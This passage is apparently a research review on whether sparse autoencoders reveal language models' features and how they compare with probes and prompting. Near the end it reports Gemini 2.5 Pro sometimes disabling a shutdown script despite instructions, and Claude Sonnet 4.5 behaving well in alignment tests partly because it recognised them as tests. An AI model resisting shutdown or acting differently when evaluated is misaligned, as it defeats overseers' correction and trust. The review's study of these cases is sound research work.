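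The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored either part of the error to the patched model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors changed a model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as random errors of equal length, at every layer. When later researchers, whose work Engels and colleagues describe, instead compared SAE errors with errors that point along the difference between two real activation vectors, the gap disappeared. SAE errors therefore seem to lie in directions that the model uses, while random directions mostly have little effect on its predictions. SAE errors are probably no worse than other realistic errors, but tests with random noise would underestimate the harm they do.

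### What the remainder may consist of

The most straightforward explanation is that SAEs miss rare features, which probably make up much of the linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) interprets the evidence this way and proposes training SAEs on a single domain instead of on all kinds of text. This could help an auditor who already knows which subject to examine, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

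A second candidate is dense structure. Activations may contain dense components, which are present on nearly every token and spread over many directions. Random noise is the extreme case. An SAE limited to 60 latents per token cannot reconstruct such components well. Engels and colleagues suspected that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense components, and the nonlinear error mostly of mistakes introduced by the SAE.

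They tested this idea on artificial activations. They treated an SAE's output as if it were a real activation vector, added noise either before or after passing it through the SAE again, and checked whether their method could tell the two kinds of noise apart. It mostly could. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added before the SAE, and the estimated SAE error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added after it. But when they built the artificial vectors from random directions, the method gave wrong results even without noise. It therefore works only if real features resemble SAE latents more than random directions, which is plausible but not proven.

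Curved features are a third possibility. A property such as the day of the week may form a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. An earlier paper by Engels and others found circular features in language models. An SAE builds its reconstruction from fixed directions, so it can only approximate a circle.

Michaud and colleagues worked out how this could affect large dictionaries. They model training as dividing a dictionary's N latents among features. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and leaves a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents, and training should minimize the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ). A feature that is a single direction needs only one latent, so each additional latent goes to the next most common feature. If a feature is a circle, however, an SAE can keep adding latents that each fire on a shorter arc, and dozens of them will each reduce the loss a little. If the circle is common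 enough, these small gains lower the total loss more than learning a rare feature would.

The effect can be large. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β, with β smaller than α, then the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, using ten times as many latents would yield only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature, which was curved, took up most of the dictionary, and only 3 million features were found with 100 million latents.

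Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, but they give the best reasons to doubt it. In their simulations, the problem arose when a feature always had the same strength, so that its points lay on a thin shell. Real features usually vary in strength. When the simulated features did too, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension, leaving the rest to learn other things. A dictionary that used many latents on curved features should also have many latents pointing in nearly the same direction, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries they checked had few. Curved features may explain some of the error, but there is little evidence so far that they use up most of a dictionary.

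### Attempts to shrink the error

The error caused by the SAE itself should be the easiest part to fix. An SAE's encoder selects the active latents in one quick step and may select the wrong ones. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks latents one at a time to fit each vector. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so poor selection by the encoder is at most a small part of the problem, though the dictionary's directions might still be wrong.

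Information from earlier in the model helped somewhat more. SAE reconstructions of the components that sum to a layer's residual stream (the previous layer's stream and the attention and MLP outputs) predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. This could help researchers who trace circuits, since they already use several dictionaries, but most of the error remains unexplained.

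Delisle and Tan found a larger gain in November 2026 by removing the dominant direction from the activations, training the SAE on what was left, and adding the direction back at the end. In three of their models, an ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild this direction on tokens with extreme activations, and the change freed them for other features. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9%, but about 22% of the variance there is still unexplained. In the other models they tested, the error fell by only 0.8–4.9%. The fault was serious in some models, but it probably explains little of what Engels and colleagues saw, because they used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the dominant direction barely distorts the error figures.

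Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction varies by about the same amount. It cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, slightly more than removing the direction did in the same comparison. But it raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value, because the SAE no longer prioritized the dominant direction.

### What an incomplete dictionary can still do

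One commenter under Bushnaq's post agreed that SAEs greatly reduce a model's effective compute, and that this loss is bad and easy to overlook. The commenter still guessed that SAEs could be useful, and proposed judging them by the tasks they help with.

The case for this view is that many uses don't require the model to run on the SAE's reconstruction. A researcher who wants to steer one latent can compute the error, add it back, and change only that latent. The rest of the model then runs on the original activations plus that one change. Work on the Qwen model that slipped into Chinese, for example, needed one good latent for Chinese text, regardless of how many other features the dictionary lacked. Larger dictionaries also did better on most of Gao and colleagues' other tests, such as whether some latent matches a known property of a text, like its sentiment, although the error did not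 disappear.

This defence applies to labelling some of a model's parts, but it helps little with explaining most of the computation and even less with ruling out hidden behaviour. An auditor would at least want to know what the missing part does, which average loss does not reveal. Another participant in the discussion suggested that people who train SAEs should spend some time talking to the degraded model to learn how it is worse, and others wanted its scores on standard tests, subject by subject. One participant said researchers had done only a little of this.

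## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the model uses, because its loss doesn't depend on whether its latents match them. Researchers can't check for a match directly in a real language model, because the true features are unknown. They have had to look for indirect signs of a mismatch, such as dictionaries that differ from one another or good scores where there should be little to find.

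### A latent for words that begin with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents for the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is known for every word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary they found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase l and tokens starting with a capital L. This is called feature splitting, and it also produced eleven latents for San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. The splitting does little harm for the letter L, since both latents are easy to find and label.

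Another dictionary, for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, had a more serious problem. One of its latents seems to represent "starts with S" and detects such words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms). But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, detects the S. A latent for the word "short" fires instead.

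Chanin and colleagues then looked for where the S information had gone. The "short" latent's arrow points only about a fifth as much in the probe's S direction as the main S latent's does, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the S component from its arrow, switching it off had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption.

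The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are vectors of length one at right angles, and that the model represents the word "short" as their sum. Two latents, one for each vector, rebuild the sum exactly with an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two vectors, it rebuilds the sum exactly by itself at strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. This never causes an error, because every "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, its latent absorbed the other's direction.

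They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption gives sceptics a concrete reason not to trust a latent's failure to fire. A latent labelled "deception" might miss one kind of lie because a narrower latent fires instead, and examining the texts on which the "deception" latent does fire would not reveal the gap.

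Defenders of SAEs can answer that the information is still in the dictionary, in a different latent, and that a better design might move it to the right one. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, proposes an SAE that learns features in a hierarchy, and uses the first-letter test to measure absorption. That test covers only spelling, so it is less clear how often latents for more abstract concepts fail to fire when they should.

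### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs found a model's own features, a larger dictionary should contain the latents of a smaller one plus some that the smaller one had no room for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this prediction in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

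They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent that lowered the smaller dictionary's error had added information, while one that raised it mostly duplicated something already there. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error, and the others tended to raise it.

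Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and the smallest dictionary reconstructed text containing that phrase noticeably worse than other text. So small dictionaries are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary was also incomplete, with no features for some London boroughs.

But some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents of a smaller dictionary at once, so the larger dictionaries were not simply more complete. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent, even though the model may have no such feature.

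To see how often an SAE's latents can be broken into simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs. It reconstructed each direction from about four of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

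This is good evidence against a single correct size, but weaker evidence that the Einstein latent is a mistake. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the arrows, so the listed parts leave much of the Einstein arrow unexplained. The model might also build its own representation of Einstein from "scientist" and "German", in which case both descriptions are right. Leask and colleagues do not know whether canonical units exist. They studied two models, neither with a very large dictionary, and suggest trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. That is sensible advice for someone steering a model, but an auditor who wants a full inventory has no such task to guide the choice.

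### The same data and a different random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

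Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents than smaller ones. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. A single training run therefore misses readable latents that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a universal list of the features the model uses.

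The variation between seeds depends partly on the type of SAE. TopK dictionaries varied more than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement between seeds.

The fullest defence came in June 2026, when Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues published *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

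The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared deleting random stable latents with deleting four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones fire less often. Deleting the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable latents.

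Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model, and also found that training on up to 10 billion tokens left about 8% of latents unstable.

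A dictionary's common latents can therefore be mostly reproducible. This helps anyone who wants to label a model's common features, but it is less reassuring to an auditor. The unstable latents are the rarer ones, and a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular string of characters would probably look like a rare surface detail.

Features that appear across seeds can still be wrong, because every seed can be expected to make a mistake that lowers the loss, as absorption does.

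### Readable latents in a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether SAEs also seem to find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained SAEs on these networks, had a language model describe a sample of latents, and tested whether the descriptions could identify the tokens on which each latent fired.

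In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. As a control, the trained model was given a fresh random vector in place of each word, so that no word looked the same twice, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The method can therefore fail, but it doesn't fail just because a network is untrained.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse. Most words are absent most of the time, and a random network can still turn a given word into a similar vector each time it appears. An SAE can then assign a latent to that word, and "fires on this word" accurately describes the latent. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, latents covered more tokens in later layers, as expected if they became more abstract. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

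High average readability scores were a large part of the case for SAEs in 2023, but a sceptic can fairly conclude that such a score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The evidence does not support a stronger criticism. Among the smallest models, trained networks scored higher than random ones, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had found the same in its one-layer model. Heap and colleagues call the usual measures useful but insufficient, and accept that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation. The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to one idea in several languages would be hard to get from a random network.

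Stability between seeds also distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score well.

### Known features and frozen dictionaries

In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tackled the problem in two ways. One experiment used artificial activations, so the researchers knew which features the SAEs should find. They built each sample by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then gave four types of SAE the correct settings, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

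When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained most of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a variant that shares the allowance of active latents across many tokens, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

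The 9% figure therefore partly reflects the particular designs tested, since TopK, the simplest way of limiting active latents, did much better. The researchers argue that real activations would be harder, because their artificial features were independent. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations between features.

That may be too strong, since their test was harder in one respect, with more active features per dimension than the dictionaries they trained on real models. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, a simple reading of any one feature typically picks up interference about 0.44 times that feature's strength. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the figure would be about 0.26. But nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma.

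The other experiment used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. It compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The frozen decoder's directions stayed fixed, while the soft-frozen decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The frozen encoder's rows stayed fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma.

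| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing one fact without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen sparse autoencoder scored 0.88 on readability, and the trained one scored 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection. The editing test swaps latents between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, then checks that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

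No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure, so the researchers' claim that the baselines "match" them is true only if one picks the best baseline for each measure. In the researchers' significance tests, the trained SAEs were significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30 comparisons, at detection in 21 and at editing in 20. The gaps are still small for a comparison between learning and chance. The editing test was also a poor measure, because in a later Gemma layer and in Llama every version, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

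The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. An arrow with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The arrow can therefore have a substantial similarity to a real feature, and its encoder is free to learn when to fire. Tighter limits leave less room for this. With the limit at 0.95, the detection score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, but the variance explained dropped to 0.69.

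The researchers describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the frozen versions alongside it. This seems right. Few of the papers that reported good scores included this comparison, which weakens many earlier claims.

### How many latents should fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong*, which first appeared in 2025, that L0 has a right value and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, a choice between a readable code and an accurate one.

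An SAE can have a lower error when one of its directions is wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each with strength 1. They occur together in 60% of samples, and each occurs alone in 20%. The SAE may use only one latent per sample. If its two directions match the features exactly, it misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.6. If the second direction points halfway between the features instead, the SAE makes no error when both are present or when the first is alone, and an error of 0.5 when the second is alone. The average falls to 0.1.

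Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data and found that they learned mixtures of the true features when L0, the average number of active latents, was too low. The data had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent in the trained SAE was a mixture, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. In a smaller experiment, they started the SAE at the correct answer with L0 slightly too low, and training moved it away. They also proved that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error in such cases. These results undermine the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to choose the one with the lowest error at a given L0.

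Features that rarely occur together also cause problems. If L0 is too low, a latent for French poetry might acquire a negative component of Harry Potter. Steering with that latent would then push the model away from Harry Potter as well, which may be one reason steering with SAEs gives unpredictable results.

The right L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the directions in their artificial dictionaries overlapped least at the correct L0, so they used overlap to estimate it for real models. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this gave an L0 of around 200, which was also where small groups of latents were best at detecting known concepts. Many public SAEs use an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the overlap was sometimes nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, and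 that a single value may be too low for some latents and too high for others.

For defenders of SAEs, this is the most encouraging of the failures because it suggests a repair. Some disappointing results may have come from dictionaries with a badly chosen L0, and JumpReLU SAEs on the artificial data settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties. But the repair conflicts with the aim of getting dictionaries trained from different seeds to agree. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. The comparison is loose because they worked on GPT-2, not Gemma or Llama, but a researcher who chose L0 for this agreement would have moved away from the higher values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend.

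## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, and Google DeepMind's change of course in 2025

Researchers can test whether an SAE's latents are useful, even though they can't check them against a model's true features. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with much simpler tools on the same tasks, such as detecting a concept in a model's activations or making the model talk about one. Stephen Casper had called for this kind of evidence in 2023, when he asked why interpretability tools were not already more helpful on real problems. The SAEs mostly did worse than the simpler tools, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, changed its priorities.

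### How a linear probe works

The simple tool that SAEs most often have to beat is the linear probe, a classifier that detects one known property from a model's activations. Suppose a developer wants to know when a user is asking for something harmful. She can build a probe in three steps:

1. She collects prompts that ask for something harmful and prompts that don't, and labels each one.
2. She runs them through the model and saves the activation vector h at one chosen layer.
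3. A program finds a list of weights w, one for each number in h, that brings sigmoid(h·w) as close as possible to 1 for the harmful prompts and 0 for the others.

Here h·w means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products, and the sigmoid function maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. With w = (3, −1), an activation vector of (1, 0.5) gives a sum of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92, while (−1, 0.5) gives −3.5 and 0.03. Difference-in-means is an even simpler method that needs no fitting. It sets w to the average vector of the harmful prompts minus the average vector of the other prompts.

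An SAE latent does almost the same calculation as a probe, since the encoder also takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a simple function to it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. But a probe's direction comes from labelled examples, sometimes fewer than 150, while an SAE's directions come from a very large number of unlabelled activation vectors.

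A dense probe, which uses every number in the activation vector, should usually beat an SAE-based probe on examples like those it was fitted to. Researchers hoped SAEs would do better on unfamiliar examples, because a dense probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If all the harmful training prompts end in a full stop, for instance, the probe may partly learn to detect full stops. A sparse SAE probe is a classifier that uses only a few SAE latents. If those latents match real concepts, it should be less likely to pick up such patterns.

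### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this hope in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts from the layer 20 activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a published test set, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

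They made the task harder with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. One was an instruction to act out the request as a character in a coming-of-age show. They also included harmless requests that contain harmful-looking text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The important test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some contained two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, and others contained new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters. The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

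The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training examples, 1.0 on new examples of the same kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only the best SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

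The team suspected that its SAEs needed more training on conversation, since the original Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on ordinary text. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap. The researchers also fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored less than 0.002 below the probe on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below on unfamiliar ones. Reconstruction error was therefore part of the problem, mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

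Smith and colleagues gave several other possible reasons for the result. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them badly, which better training might fix. Latents for accidental patterns may be as easy to use as latents for the real signal. Or harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts at all, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly here. The last possibility is the most troubling, because safety researchers want to detect things like harmful intent.

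The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the data, a benefit the scores don't reflect. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. The researchers cleaned up such differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too.

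### A wider search for an advantage

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test than one on a single concept in a single model. They used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. One question was whether a news headline had appeared on the front page, and another was whether the second half of a prompt followed logically from the first. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

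They chose conditions in which an ordinary probe should struggle. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, deliberately mislabelled up to half of the examples, or tested on texts from a different source. A method that selects from existing meaningful concepts should need less data and be less affected by misleading data.

They also measured what SAEs would add for someone who already has other tools. For each dataset they trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression (a linear probe), chose the one that did best on validation examples, and recorded its score on the test examples. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates and counted any rise in the test score as the benefit of having SAEs. They found no consistent benefit in any of the four conditions, and newer SAE designs were not significantly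 better than older ones.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) describes several apparent wins for SAEs that disappeared when they were compared with stronger baselines. For example, when SAE probes could use the highest activation of each latent anywhere in a text, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7% against a probe that could also combine information from the whole text. Earlier claims for SAEs that lacked such a comparison may have had the same weakness.

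A commenter on their post objected that even an ideal SAE could lose this comparison. The researchers used the same layer for every dataset, and the model may not represent the relevant concept there. A dense probe can still score decently by combining hundreds of weakly related features, while the SAE probe may use only 16 or 128 latents. The commenter thought the results should not count for much against the main uses of SAEs, such as tracing circuits when nobody knows in advance what to look for. This is a fair point about what the experiment can show about a model's features, but it is less help to somebody who needs a detector. Someone replied that if SAEs describe the model's own concepts, but those aren't the concepts people care about, SAEs are much less useful in practice.

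### Five hundred concepts to detect and to steer

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared methods on steering as well as detection. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published labels for Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE had a latent for each one, at least according to the labels. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote example texts, and the supervised methods trained on 144 labelled examples. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch detectors that only matched words.

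In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 therefore scores lower than one rated 2, 1 and 1, which scores 1.2.

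| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the benchmark team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
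| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The low detection score of 0.695 is mostly due to poor labels. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a decent detector under some other label. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling. But a method that just counts words scored almost the same, which suggests the detection test was fairly easy.

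Prompting was by far the best method for steering. The linear probe, though very good at detection, steered worse than the SAE. Evidently, the direction that best separates two groups of texts is often a poor one for steering the model. Not every simple method beat SAEs at both tasks, but difference-in-means did, and it takes almost no compute.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* in May 2026 with what they call a partial rebuttal. They labelled latents with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. If a latent fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others, they gave it that label. They dropped latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. These latents steered the model almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting.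 Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Their result shows that SAE dictionaries contain much better steering directions than *AxBench* suggested. But they kept only the best matches, so it doesn't show that a dictionary will have a good direction for a concept somebody chooses in advance. Their method also needs a labelled dataset, and anyone who has one can compute a difference-in-means direction without an SAE.

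### What Google DeepMind dropped and what it kept

Smith and colleagues announced alongside the harmful-intent results that their team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. The team would instead work on comparing versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

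The team kept SAEs as a tool. The researchers wrote that they did not think SAEs were useless or want everyone to stop working on them, and that they might return to SAE research if somebody made progress on the main problems. They were particularly hopeful about using SAEs to explore mysterious failures in models. They thought further SAE research should study the method's limits instead of trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. In December 2025 the team released Gemma Scope 2.

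Smith and colleagues called the results of their own experiment disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify the change. They also considered the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues, the steering results in *AxBench*, and a study in which SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The few clear wins for SAEs mostly involved simple concepts in unusual settings, such as stopping a model from writing one particular kind of code. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods.

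The team also gave up the more ambitious hope that SAEs might find the true set of concepts inside a model, which had been part of their appeal. It now thought that current SAEs were far from doing so, citing problems such as feature absorption, and was unsure whether such a set exists. It thought SAEs would probably not be a "magic bullet" and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

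There are two reasons to be careful about how much this proves. Most of these tests involve concepts that people can already name and label, which gives probes an advantage. Most also used Gemma Scope dictionaries, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work suggests that many public SAEs have a poor L0 setting. But Smith and colleagues had good reason to want SAEs to do well, since they were judging their own team's work, and Kantamneni and Engels also wrote that they wanted SAEs to win.

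### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a general argument from this experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that it had given up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It now chose problems that seemed important for making advanced AI safe and used whatever method worked. Each project needs a "North Star", a goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on current models that should track progress towards that goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading what the model writes while it reasons.

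SAEs were its main example of what goes wrong without such tasks. For about half of 2024, the team had tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much in that time. Nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or what reducing it slightly would make possible. Asking whether SAEs helped with particular tasks gave clearer answers.

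One of the team's investigations shows why it favours simple methods. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told that the computer would soon shut it down. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Applying interpretability tools to such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers read its written reasoning first. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Segerie had predicted in 2023 that ordinary prompting would explain worrying behaviour before interpretability did, and in this case he was right. Reading a model's reasoning would be a poor guide, though, if the model hid its real reasons.

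A second example used a model's internals with hardly any understanding of them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in its alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, some misbehaviour reappeared. SAEs did no better than this method.

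### Why Nanda gave up on full understanding

In July 2025, a few months before these posts, Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where Olah had made his case in 2021. According to the podcast's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

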